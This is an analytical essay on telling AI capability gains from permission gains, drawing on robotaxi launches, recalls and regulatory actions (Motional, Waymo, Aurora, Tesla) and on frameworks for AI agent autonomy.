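# Telling capability gains from permission gains in apparent AI progress

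## What a public AI milestone can and cannot show

A public AI milestone occurs when an AI system starts doing something in public that it did not do before. For example, a taxi carries a paying passenger with nobody at the wheel, or software issues a prescription without a doctor. The system's capability may have grown, or someone may have widened its permission. Capability is what a system can do at a stated failure rate, under stated conditions and with a stated amount of human help. Permission is what the developer, operator, user or regulator allows it to do. The two changes can look identical from outside, yet journalists, investors and forecasters often treat milestones as measurements of how capable AI has become.

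### One launch in Las Vegas

On December 2, 2026, Motional, Hyundai Motor Group's self-driving unit, began selling robotaxi rides through the Uber app in Las Vegas with no one behind the wheel. *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (Nam, 2026) reports that the cars serve the Strip and downtown at ordinary fares, and that the launch followed a pilot begun in 2022. During the pilot, the cars carried safety monitors (employees inside a vehicle who can stop it or take over), according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). The visible change is that the cars no longer carry these monitors. At least four things could explain why this happened in December 2026.

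The natural reading is that the software has improved and now fails less often on the same streets, and some evidence supports this. Motional stopped its earlier commercial plans and rebuilt its driving technology, according to AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), a digest of press coverage. When its cars returned to the Uber app in March 2026, with an operator still behind the wheel, Motional credited an "AI-first" driving system with handling hundreds of pick-up and drop-off points.

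Alternatively, the company's risk tolerance may have risen. Risk tolerance is the highest failure rate that the party deciding on deployment will accept, and companies rarely publish it. Motional had a reason to hurry because Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, expects the group to close the gap with the leaders in autonomous driving within two years, as Nam reported. Motional had also announced in March that driverless service should begin by the end of the year, and it launched four weeks before that deadline. Its engineers may have predicted accurately when the software would be ready, or the deadline may have pushed the company to accept a higher failure rate. The launch date is consistent with both explanations, and nothing in the public record shows that anyone relaxed a standard.

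A public milestone may reflect a change in the rules. On August 20, 2026, Nevada's transportation regulator approved three applications to carry paying passengers in fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. According to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), one of them allows Aviari Services up to 1,000 cars in the first year. Aviari appears to be Uber's applicant, because Ranked News' *Tesla, Uber, and Waymo all get the OK* (2026) describes a permit of the same size as Uber's and says it covers Uber's partnerships with the robotaxi companies Motional and Zoox.

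The remaining explanation is that human backup has become cheaper. Backup means the people who supervise, correct or rescue a system while it works, on site or remotely. A monitor in every car costs at least one wage per car. A remote worker who steps in only when a car signals for help can serve several cars, so an operator might drop the monitor while the software still needs regular rescue. Motional's remote staff can recommend, for example, that a car avoid a certain road, but the vehicle still does the driving. The industry calls this remote assistance. AiSeek reports that the staff do not steer, which would be remote driving. An operator can also move its backup without reducing it. The Drive (2026) found Tesla's monitors following its "unmonitored" robotaxis in separate cars.

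Dates and quantities help a little to rule out explanations. The first driverless ride came fifteen weeks after the Nevada vote, so the vote was probably not the last obstacle, although the permit may have been issued later and come with conditions to satisfy. The fleet limit did not hold Motional back, since Uber's partners are allowed up to 1,000 cars between them and Motional offered riders fewer than two dozen. Motional says rapid expansion depends on a new vehicle platform and cheaper sensors and computing.

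A similar lag occurred in California. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave the robotaxi developer Nuro a permit for driverless testing in May 2026, but Nuro and its partners did not announce the start of that testing until November 24. Nuro ran tests on a closed course and in simulation before removing the driver. Someone who dated Nuro's progress by its permit would be six months early. The reverse mistake, dating the software by the launch, is harder to catch because software has no public equivalent of a permit date.

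### What "Level 4" means

The company or the press called the cars Level 4 both in the March service, which had an operator, and in the December service, which did not. The label comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts driving features into six levels. At Levels 1 and 2 the system steers, controls speed or does both, while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible for the rest. At Level 3 the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the system can also bring the car to a safe state if something breaks, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on the hazard lights, without needing a human to respond. It does this only within its operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks in which it is allowed to work.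 Level 5 has no such limits.

According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish a driving feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on what it designed the feature to do. A Level 4 prototype with a test driver aboard is still Level 4, which is why the label could stay the same in Las Vegas while the human arrangement changed. The level also doesn't rank sophistication. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because their environment is simple enough to allow it.

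The Level 4 label also allows a car to have a remote human assistant. But if the car sometimes depends on a remote person to handle an emergency, the feature belongs at Level 3. SAE International adds that this would not make it unsafe.

Operating domains are a better clue because their limits generally reflect what the technology can do, though they may also reflect revenue prospects or a manufacturer's approach to risk. Motional's first service area excludes highways and the airport. The law could explain the airport's exclusion, because Nevada requires any approved company to get separate authorization from the county's aviation department before serving it. Highways could be excluded because of the software, the company's caution or its commercial priorities.

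### Autonomy as a choice

The same ambiguity affects AI agents, software systems that use AI models to take actions such as running code or editing files. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to operate without its user. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and they distinguish five roles for the user.

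In their running example, a user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same while the user's role changes. As an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports when asked. As a collaborator, the user divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them. As a consultant, the user gives feedback on the agent's plan and sources but no longer does the work. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs a password, hits an obstacle or needs approval for something consequential. As an observer, the user receives a finished report and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch. Someone who saw only the operator and observer versions would probably conclude that the technology had become much more capable, when a developer had only changed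 how the user and agent divide the work.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a procedure for a company, in their case ExxonMobil. They rate every system twice. A capability level from C1 to C5 records what the system can do, and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5 records what the organization authorizes. The decision has two steps:

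1. Assess the capability level. This sets a ceiling, so that a C4 system may receive at most A4.
2. Choose the allowed level by asking whether the risk is acceptable, given how much harm an error could do, whether people can reverse it and who answers for it. If the risk is too high, choose a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, do not deploy the system without a redesign.

| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) | Capability (Zheng and colleagues) |
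|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A1: a person does the task and calls the agent for parts of it | C1: returns results when called |
| 2 | Collaborator | A2: the agent advises, people act | C2: reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | Consultant | A3: the agent acts under supervision | C3: completes tasks that people define |
| 4 | Approver | A4: people set goals and limits, without approving each step | C4: plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
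| 5 | Observer | A5: people set policies only | C5: runs a whole operation |

The rows have the same number but little else in common. At Feng and colleagues' fourth level, an approver still signs off on consequential actions, whereas A4 requires no approval for individual actions.

Both deployed systems that Zheng and colleagues describe run one level below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that collects drilling measurements. They rate it C4 but hold it at A3, with a person approving consequential repairs, because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company only lets it advise, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well.

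How such a system moves up matters most for interpreting milestones. Zheng and colleagues note that an organization could start the data system at A2, where it recommends repairs, then build confidence and better ways to reverse errors, and advance it to A3, where it carries out the repairs. They see no need to reassess capability along the way. The organization could then truthfully announce that its AI had begun repairing data pipelines, even though the software might not have changed.

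This evidence is thin. It covers two systems at one company, rated by the company's own employees, with no published failure rates, and the question of how much ratings vary between assessments is left for later. It does establish that at least one large organization knowingly gives AI less autonomy than it thinks the AI could handle, so outsiders cannot assume that an AI's deployed autonomy matches its ability.

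Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's capability with what they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its score falls below a threshold, testers repeat the tasks with a user who may approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The result is the least human help the agent needs to reach the threshold. They offer this as an early idea and report no results from it. It is slightly inconsistent with their own definition of autonomy, because the minimum help an agent needs depends on its capability, while designers can choose to involve the user more than that. Still, this minimum is the right quantity to ask for when separating capability gains from permission gains, and launch announcements normally omit it.

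### A simple model of the launch date

Suppose a driving system fails $f(t)$ times per million miles at time $t$, in a fixed operating domain and with a fixed amount of human help. A launch needs three conditions:

1. The failure rate is at or below the tolerance $\tau$, so $f(t) \le \tau$.
2. The law allows the service.
3. The operator can bear the cost of the human backup.

If each condition stays met once it is met, the launch date is the latest of the three dates:

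$$T = \max(t_{\text{failure}}, t_{\text{law}}, t_{\text{backup}}).$$

The last condition to be met is the binding constraint, and it sets the launch date. The four explanations correspond to only three conditions because better software, which lowers $f$, and higher tolerance, which raises $\tau$, both help meet the first condition.

Suppose a system starts at 8 failures per million miles and its failure rate halves every year, so that $f(t) = 8 \times 2^{-t}$. If the law and the backup are already in place, an operator that tolerates 1 failure per million miles launches in year 3, while one that tolerates 4 launches the same system in year 1. Each doubling of the tolerance brings the launch forward by a year. The table adds cases in which the other conditions are met late.

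| Tolerance | Law allows it from | Backup affordable from | Launch | Failures per million miles at launch | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 0 | year 0 | year 3 | 1 | failure rate against tolerance |
| 4 | year 0 | year 0 | year 1 | 4 | failure rate against tolerance |
| 4 | year 0 | year 2 | year 2 | 2 | cost of backup |
| 1 | year 4 | year 0 | year 4 | 0.5 | law |
| 4 | year 4 | year 0 | year 4 | 0.5 | law |

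The software follows the same path in every row, but the launch falls anywhere from year 1 to year 4. An observer who sees the year 1 launch and assumes a tolerance of 1 credits the developer with two years of progress that have not happened. An observer can also make the opposite error. Where the law prevents a launch until year 4, a tolerant operator's software has been good enough for three years, but the service appears suddenly and looks like a breakthrough.

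In the last two rows, the cautious operator and the tolerant one launch on the same day with the same failure rate, so we can't infer their tolerances from the date. The date shows only that the other two conditions had been met by then. Identifying the binding constraint takes separately dated evidence, such as the permits in Nevada and California. Formal methods such as signal detection theory can separate ability from willingness to act, but they need far more data than a launch date.

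The model is crude in several ways. Regulators can withdraw permission, so a condition that has been met may not stay met. Companies, insurers and regulators may each have their own tolerance, in which case the strictest party with a veto decides. Failures range from a blocked lane to a death, and nobody would use the same threshold for both. The three conditions also interact. If remote helpers become cheaper, an operator can afford more of them per car, which lowers the failure rate passengers experience even though the software has not changed.

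### What a clean record can prove

The model treats $f(t)$ as known, but the operator has only an estimate, which can be very imprecise for rare failures.

Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a certain kind of failure. If such failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda n = -\ln 0.05$, or about 3. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. A million miles without a failure are still compatible with a true rate of 3 failures per million miles. To show that a failure occurs at most once in 100 million miles, a fleet needs to drive about 300 million miles without one. A single failure in $n$ miles raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

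In the invented example, the operator with a tolerance of 4 needs 750,000 clean miles to support its decision, and the operator with a tolerance of 1 needs 3 million. A higher tolerance therefore speeds up a launch in two ways, because the software can be worse and the test can be shorter. The choice of 95% confidence is also a kind of tolerance. An operator content with 80% needs little more than half as many miles, and the public would see no difference.

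Motional reports more than 1 million autonomous miles in Las Vegas, according to AiSeek, but that total includes miles with safety operators aboard, and the company has not disclosed the driverless share. Miles with an operator are weaker evidence about driving without one, because the operator may have prevented failures. A count of interventions helps only if someone works out what would have happened without them. For illustration, if 100,000 of those miles had been driverless and without a failure, they would still be consistent with a rate of up to 30 failures per million miles.

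The first months of service will not settle the matter either. Twenty cars that each cover 150 miles a day, which is a guess, would take eleven months to drive a million miles. By then the developer would have updated the software, so strictly speaking the earlier miles would be evidence about an older system. We would expect a small fleet to have a spotless first year if its software were excellent, but also if it were several times worse than its operator believes.

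### Where the split blurs

Capability and permission also influence each other, which limits how cleanly anyone can assign a milestone to one of them.

Permission to operate in public gives a company experience that it can use to improve its system. In *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, Major (2026), Motional's chief executive, wrote that more than 130,000 public rides had taught the company a lot, and presented the supervised phase as a way to collect customer feedback. This is the company's own account, and passengers' feedback probably improves pick-ups and comfort more than collision avoidance. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it has large effects in the model. Suppose the invented system's failure rate halves every six months once it is in public service. The tolerant operator launches in year 1 at 4 failures per million miles and reaches 1 in year 2. By year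 3, when the cautious operator launches at 1, the tolerant operator is down to 0.25. A comparison that year would correctly find that the tolerant operator has the better software. That advantage began as a difference in permission, and creating it exposed passengers and other road users to extra risk.

Removing people also changes what is being measured. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) object to treating an agent's autonomy as independent of its agency, meaning what it can perceive and affect. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so reliable work requires limiting what the agent can affect. An agent that scans new legislation and writes briefings can run almost unattended because it cannot alter any official record, while one that files contracts needs closer supervision. Their argument is conceptual, and the curves they use to illustrate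 the trade-off are not based on data. It does identify a real problem, though, because a failure rate recorded under supervision depends on both the system and its supervisors, and may change when the supervisors are removed. A statement of capability therefore has to include the amount of human help.

A good record also persuades people to grant permission. A regulator or manager who allows more after studying a year of safe operation may have lowered their estimate of the failure rate without changing their tolerance for failure, while one who allows more because a competitor has launched has raised their tolerance. The permit is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the reasoning behind the decision, preferably written down before the launch, and the failure data the decision-maker had at the time.

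## Waymo's freeways and Aurora's trucks: permission given and taken back

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026, began returning in late July and stopped again in November. The software is unlikely to have improved and deteriorated on that schedule. The withdrawals are informative because a company that recalls a product in the United States must describe the defect in writing. Waymo's filings date the failures and identify the internal committees that responded, details that launch announcements rarely include.

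| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | California lets Waymo test cars without a driver, including on highways | Rule |
| January 2024 | Waymo starts driverless freeway rides for employees in Phoenix | Company decision |
| March 2024 | California lets Waymo sell driverless rides on roads that include freeways | Rule |
| November 2025 | Public freeway rides begin in California | Company decision, possibly after software gains |
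| April 2026 | Waymo restricts freeway driving after six cars enter closed zones in Phoenix | Company's estimate of the risk |
| May 19, 2026 | Waymo restricts it again after seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | Company's estimate of the risk |
| June 16–29, 2026 | Waymo updates every driverless car and expands remote assistance | Software and human backup |
| Late July 2026 | Public freeway rides begin to return | Company decision |
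| November 11, 2026 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways | Rule |
| By November 17, 2026 | Waymo stops driverless freeway rides in every state | Company decision |
| November 20, 2026 | Waymo announces a second freeway recall, with no final fix | No change in permission |

### Twenty months of unused permission

California allowed driverless freeway testing about seven years before the public could book a freeway ride. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Waymo its first permit to test without a safety driver in October 2018, and the permit covered highways with 65 mph limits, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). Companies need a second approval, from the California Public Utilities Commission, to charge passengers. In March 2024 the commission let Waymo sell driverless rides on the San Francisco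 Peninsula and in Los Angeles, including on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in November 2025, as Nusca (2026) reports in *What California regulators want from Waymo*.

The law was not what held Waymo back during those twenty months. Waymo spent part of that time driving its own employees on freeways, which could mean that its software was not yet good enough, or just as easily that the software was good enough in 2024 but managers wanted more proof. To tell which, an outsider would need freeway failure rates for March 2024 and November 2025, both measured with the same amount of human help.

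Dating progress by permits can also mislead. Waymo's public freeway rides started on November 12, 2025. In a letter to the utilities commission, Waymo cites a DMV approval of November 21, which came with a new map of where its cars could operate and could easily be mistaken for the approval that opened the freeways.

### Who decides inside Waymo

Once the legal requirements were met, the decision was Waymo's. In 2025 it published twelve acceptance criteria that it applies before a major change, such as a safety-relevant software update, a new operating area or a new vehicle. *Safe to Deploy*, the company's summary of that work, gives the aim as "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning that the risk left after testing and mitigation is acceptably low.

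Under the criteria, the system has to meet its stated requirements, perform well for the particular use and location, and have its known risks under control. Waymo also needs monitoring in place to catch new risks. It uses both numerical evidence and expert judgment because it holds that no single metric can establish safety. Two internal bodies, a Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board, check that the remaining risk stays within targets set beforehand. After deployment, the company compares crash data with its predictions.

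Those targets are a set of tolerances for different kinds of harm, corresponding to $\tau$ in the earlier model. Setting them in advance is good practice because a standard is then harder to relax quietly as a launch date approaches. However, the summary gives no figures for them, and the people who apply them work for the company that wants to launch. An outsider can learn that Waymo judged freeway driving acceptable in November 2025, but not what failure rate it was prepared to accept.

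### The failures of April and May

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, describes how the company then restricted freeway driving twice. On April 11 one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of and responded to closures. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, until it understood the causes, and on June 8 the Safety Board decided on a recall.

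Waymo gave two reasons for the failures. Sometimes the system did not recognize the construction zone. At other times it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, so driving between cones looked like the better option. Better perception would fix only the first problem.

These events could have happened without the software getting worse. A company permits driving while its estimate of the failure rate, $\hat f$, is no higher than its tolerance, $\tau$. An incident can push $\hat f$ above $\tau$ overnight even if the true rate $f$ and the tolerance haven't changed, and the company should then withdraw permission. On this reading, the cars were as capable on May 20 as on May 17, but Waymo knew more about them.

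Alternatively, a recent update may have introduced the fault. Waymo's recall covered all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway operation, with production dates going back to March 2022, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. This is weak evidence of an old flaw, because every car receives the latest software. A bug introduced in May 2026 would also have affected a car built in 2022.

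In an earlier recall, of cars that moved off while a school bus still had its stop arm out, Waymo limited the defect to software released on or after August 20, 2025 and before November 5, 2025 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*), so it could evidently tie that defect to particular releases. The freeway filing gives no such range and identifies the recalled cars only by their ability to drive on freeways without a driver. This suggests that the weakness had existed at least since Waymo opened the freeways, and that it showed only when the cars met a certain kind of closure. The filing does not confirm this, because Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

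### A fix in two parts

Waymo says it restricted freeway driving voluntarily in May, according to Quartz (2026). When it first reported the recall to NHTSA in June, it promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" without elaborating. In the July version, Waymo describes new software that recognizes construction zones better, ranks them higher against other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and gave its remote staff more capacity to help a car that has entered a zone.

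The return to freeways was therefore partly a capability gain and partly an increase in human backup. Better recognition should reduce how often cars enter closed lanes. More remote assistance does not reduce that, but it may shorten the time a car spends among workers. Someone who measured only the outcome for passengers could not separate the two effects.

Sources also disagree about when Waymo returned to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25, but Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, dated the resumption to late July. Perhaps the cars ran for a month without public passengers. If so, "resumed" refers to two different permissions, and a timeline that mixes them will be off by five weeks.

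### California's order and the national pause

The failures recurred in the autumn. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or an injury, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The DMV cited two episodes in particular, which Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On November 6, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

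On November 11 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order restricts the permits for both public service and driverless testing, so Waymo can't run driverless cars there even without passengers (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed May 18 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

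The DMV changed the rule, but nothing suggests that it had become less tolerant of the same risk. It had accepted a remedy in the summer that did not stop the incursions, so it had reason to raise its estimate of the failure rate and to trust Waymo's next assurance less. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable.

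The order applies only in California. Waymo had opened freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, three of them in other states (Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo chose to stop driverless freeway rides there too, although the law in those states had not changed and the software, which the whole fleet shares, presumably had not either. It may have concluded that a flaw found near Burlingame would also show up in Phoenix, which had its own incursions in April. It may equally have wanted to avoid a second state regulator, or to appear cooperative while it negotiated with the first, and either aim would have led to the same pause on the same day.

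Waymo announced two recalls on November 20, Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Both appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, including those with its newer sixth-generation system. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had corrected in software before filing. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo's interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and as of November 30 the company was still working on a permanent one.

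Waymo's software probably handled most freeway driving well from November 2025 onward but handled closures badly from the start. It probably improved somewhat the following June and still handled some closures badly that November. Freeway access changed more sharply than the software did. It rose in November 2025, collapsed in May, recovered in July and collapsed again in the autumn. As a measure of the technology, the summer return probably overstated the improvement by more than the autumn ban understated it.

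### How the average can be good

Waymo's overall crash record is strong. According to Nusca, the company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse and 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians.

To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the places where it operates. They keep to passenger vehicles and comparable roads, and they adjust upward for the many minor crashes that nobody reports to the police. They then weight each area by how much Waymo drives there, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. If $r_W$ is Waymo's crash rate, $h_i$ the human rate in area $i$ and $w_i$ the share of Waymo's miles in that area, then

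$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{r_W}{\sum_i w_i h_i}.$$

An 82% reduction means Waymo's rate is 0.18 times the benchmark. Waymo did the calculation itself, and the adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate, but a gap that large would remain even if the estimate had a fairly large error. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the figure does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

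The record and the DMV's finding are compatible for three reasons. First, the benchmark counts crashes, so a car that drives at speed past a road crew and hits nobody adds miles to the record but no crashes. The DMV was judging the chance of a future injury, so it could act before one happened.

Rare conditions also barely move an average. Suppose that construction closures make up 0.1% of a fleet's miles and that its cars are twenty times as dangerous as human drivers there, but have 0.18 times the human crash rate everywhere else. To keep the sum simple, let human drivers crash equally often in both. The fleet's overall rate is then

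$$0.999 \times 0.18 + 0.001 \times 20 \approx 0.20,$$

which is still an 80% reduction. A dreadful record in closures would cost the fleet two percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the real figures probably hide freeway performance in the same way. Waymo had carried the public on freeways for only about six months of the period, so nearly all of the 270 million miles must come from surface streets.

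The remaining reason is that the failures were not independent. The spring filing lists thirteen incursions on three dates. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, whereas human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent of one another. Also, even a million miles without a failure are no evidence of how the cars handle closures if those miles included none. Both problems undermine the rule of three from the previous section, which assumed independent failures at a constant rate per mile.

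It is also unclear whether to count cars or closures. If 200 cars had each passed a different closure correctly before seven cars drove into the next one, counting cars would give 7 failures in 207 encounters, or 3.4%. Counting closures would give 1 in 201, or 0.5%. The first figure is closer to the danger that road workers faced, and the second is a better guide to how common the difficult layouts are. Waymo's spring filing contains neither figure because it lists only the closures that cars entered. Without knowing how many closures the cars met in each period, nobody outside the company can tell from thirteen incursions in the spring and eleven in the autumn whether the June software helped.

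Even a complete record might not settle whether to permit the service. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect robots to be "magnitudes safer" than humans. If Reimer is right, a regulator answerable to the public may hold the service to a stricter standard than the average human driver's record, and apply that standard to each kind of failure separately.

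### Aurora's observer

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, took permission back without reporting any failure on the road. At the start of May 2025 it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Later that month it put an observer in the seat. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that Paccar, which makes the trucks, had asked for the observer because the vehicle contained prototype parts. He maintained that the trucks could operate safely without one. The observer does not drive, and Aurora's system remains responsible for the whole trip.

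If that account is right, Aurora stopped running trucks with empty cabs because a third party with an effective veto had a stricter standard, not because the driving software or Aurora's own tolerance had changed. A count of such trucks would have dropped to zero within weeks of the launch and stayed there. That would suggest the technology had gotten worse, even though Aurora added night driving and a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, later in 2025.

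Aurora had an interest in telling the story this way, and Paccar's request deserves to be taken seriously. A driverless truck needs working backups for its brakes and steering because nobody aboard can compensate when a part fails. Doubts about prototype parts therefore raise doubt about whether the complete vehicle can run unattended, even if the software is excellent. Whether Aurora's capability was in question depends on whether "the system" means the software or the truck.

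Aurora's plans for 2026 offered a way to check whether the observers in Paccar's trucks reflected a limit of Aurora's driving system. Early in the year, Aurora was aiming to run trucks from another manufacturer, International, without an observer from the second quarter, though that target does not establish that the trucks ran. If International's trucks travel with empty cabs while Paccar's still carry observers on the same routes with the same software, the observers reflect the vehicle or its maker's caution and not Aurora's driving system. The comparison would be harder to interpret if the new trucks also came with new sensors or a later software release, because Aurora would then have changed the system and the permission together.

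## Tesla's robotaxis: removing the safety monitor

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat of every car. On January 22, 2026, it began offering rides without a monitor, the opposite of Aurora's decision to put an observer back into its trucks. Tesla controlled both the software and the decision to remove the monitors. The best outside check is the crash data Tesla must file with NHTSA, which need careful interpretation.

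| Date | Event | What visibly changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Service opens in Austin with about a dozen monitored cars | Company decision |
| December 2025 | Tesla tests cars with nobody inside | Human backup, without passengers |
| January 22, 2026 | First public rides without monitors, in "a few" cars | Human backup |
| April 2026 | Driverless cars start in Dallas and Houston | Service area |
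| May 28, 2026 | Texas authorization law takes effect | Rule |
| June 2026 | 14 driverless cars active | Fleet shrinks |
| July 2026 | Service reaches Miami, Orlando and Tampa | Service area |
| August 2026 | Austin fleet appears to run without monitors | Human backup and fleet size |
| October 2026 | 558,000 driverless miles in one week | Fleet size |

### What changed at each step

Tesla planned for human backup before the launch. In early 2025, *Tesla's robotaxi strategy looks a lot like Waymo's* (Understanding AI) described plans for a service confined to part of Austin and supported by remote operators, and noted that every earlier developer had needed many months, if not years, of testing with safety drivers. *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the public service ran for seven months before Tesla removed its first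 monitors, and that its testing of empty cars had become publicly known only the month before.

The Texas authorization law cannot explain the January date, because it took effect four months later. The remaining explanations are better software, a higher tolerance for risk, or a substitute for the monitor in the car. For some of the "unmonitored" cars, the substitute was a monitor following in a separate vehicle.

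The January step was also tiny. In mid-March, Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) still found only one driverless Tesla in the service. A company cares about the total number of crashes as well as the rate per mile. The driverless fleet later had about 12 reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, one car covering 150 miles a day would crash about once every 18 months, while a fleet driving 558,000 miles a week would crash nearly seven times a week. A company could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second with identical software. The fleet's later growth is therefore better evidence of Tesla's confidence than the launch date.

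That growth stalled in the spring. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* reported that the driverless fleet had dropped from a cumulative 25 cars in late April to 20 active cars in May, based on counts from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had told investors that safety validation was limiting the fleet's growth. He said Tesla would wait for a rewrite of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software before expanding aggressively, which pointed to late 2026 or early 2027.

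Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* reports that only 14 driverless cars were active by June, although Texas had authorized 42 Teslas. The law therefore was not what limited the number of active cars. Tesla also extended its service area around the whole Austin metropolitan area, but this is weak evidence of progress because a company can widen a service area without adding cars.

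Expansion resumed in the summer. Robotaxi Tracker listed 196 Teslas across six cities in Texas and Florida in mid-August (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*). On August 20, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) described an Austin fleet that seemed to have no monitors left. The August list may include cars that were no longer active, so mileage is a better measure of growth. Tesla's driverless cars covered 380,000 miles in the six months to late July and another 620,000 in the next six weeks, based on totals in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). They drove 558,000 miles in the week ending October 18, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026).

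This was earlier than Musk's spring timetable implied. The robotaxis run a separate branch of FSD, so they may have received the rewrite before private owners did. If so, the expansion followed a software change, as Musk had said it would. If not, Tesla expanded without meeting its own condition. A dated list of the robotaxis' software releases would do more to settle this than any mileage total.

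The newest total is especially hard to use. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles on December 2, but Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the figure might include supervised driving. The fleet could have reached that total without supervised miles only if it had averaged about a million miles a week since mid-October, nearly twice its October rate.

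### Crashes with a monitor aboard

Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin to NHTSA by mid-February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites Electrek's estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles, based on roughly 800,000 paid miles.

Both numbers need correcting. Tesla's next filing added a January crash, bringing the total to 15 by the end of that month, or one per 53,000 miles. The mileage covers only paid miles, but the crash count includes crashes in cars with no passengers. If Tesla's cars drove many miles empty between fares, the true crash rate per mile was lower than either figure.

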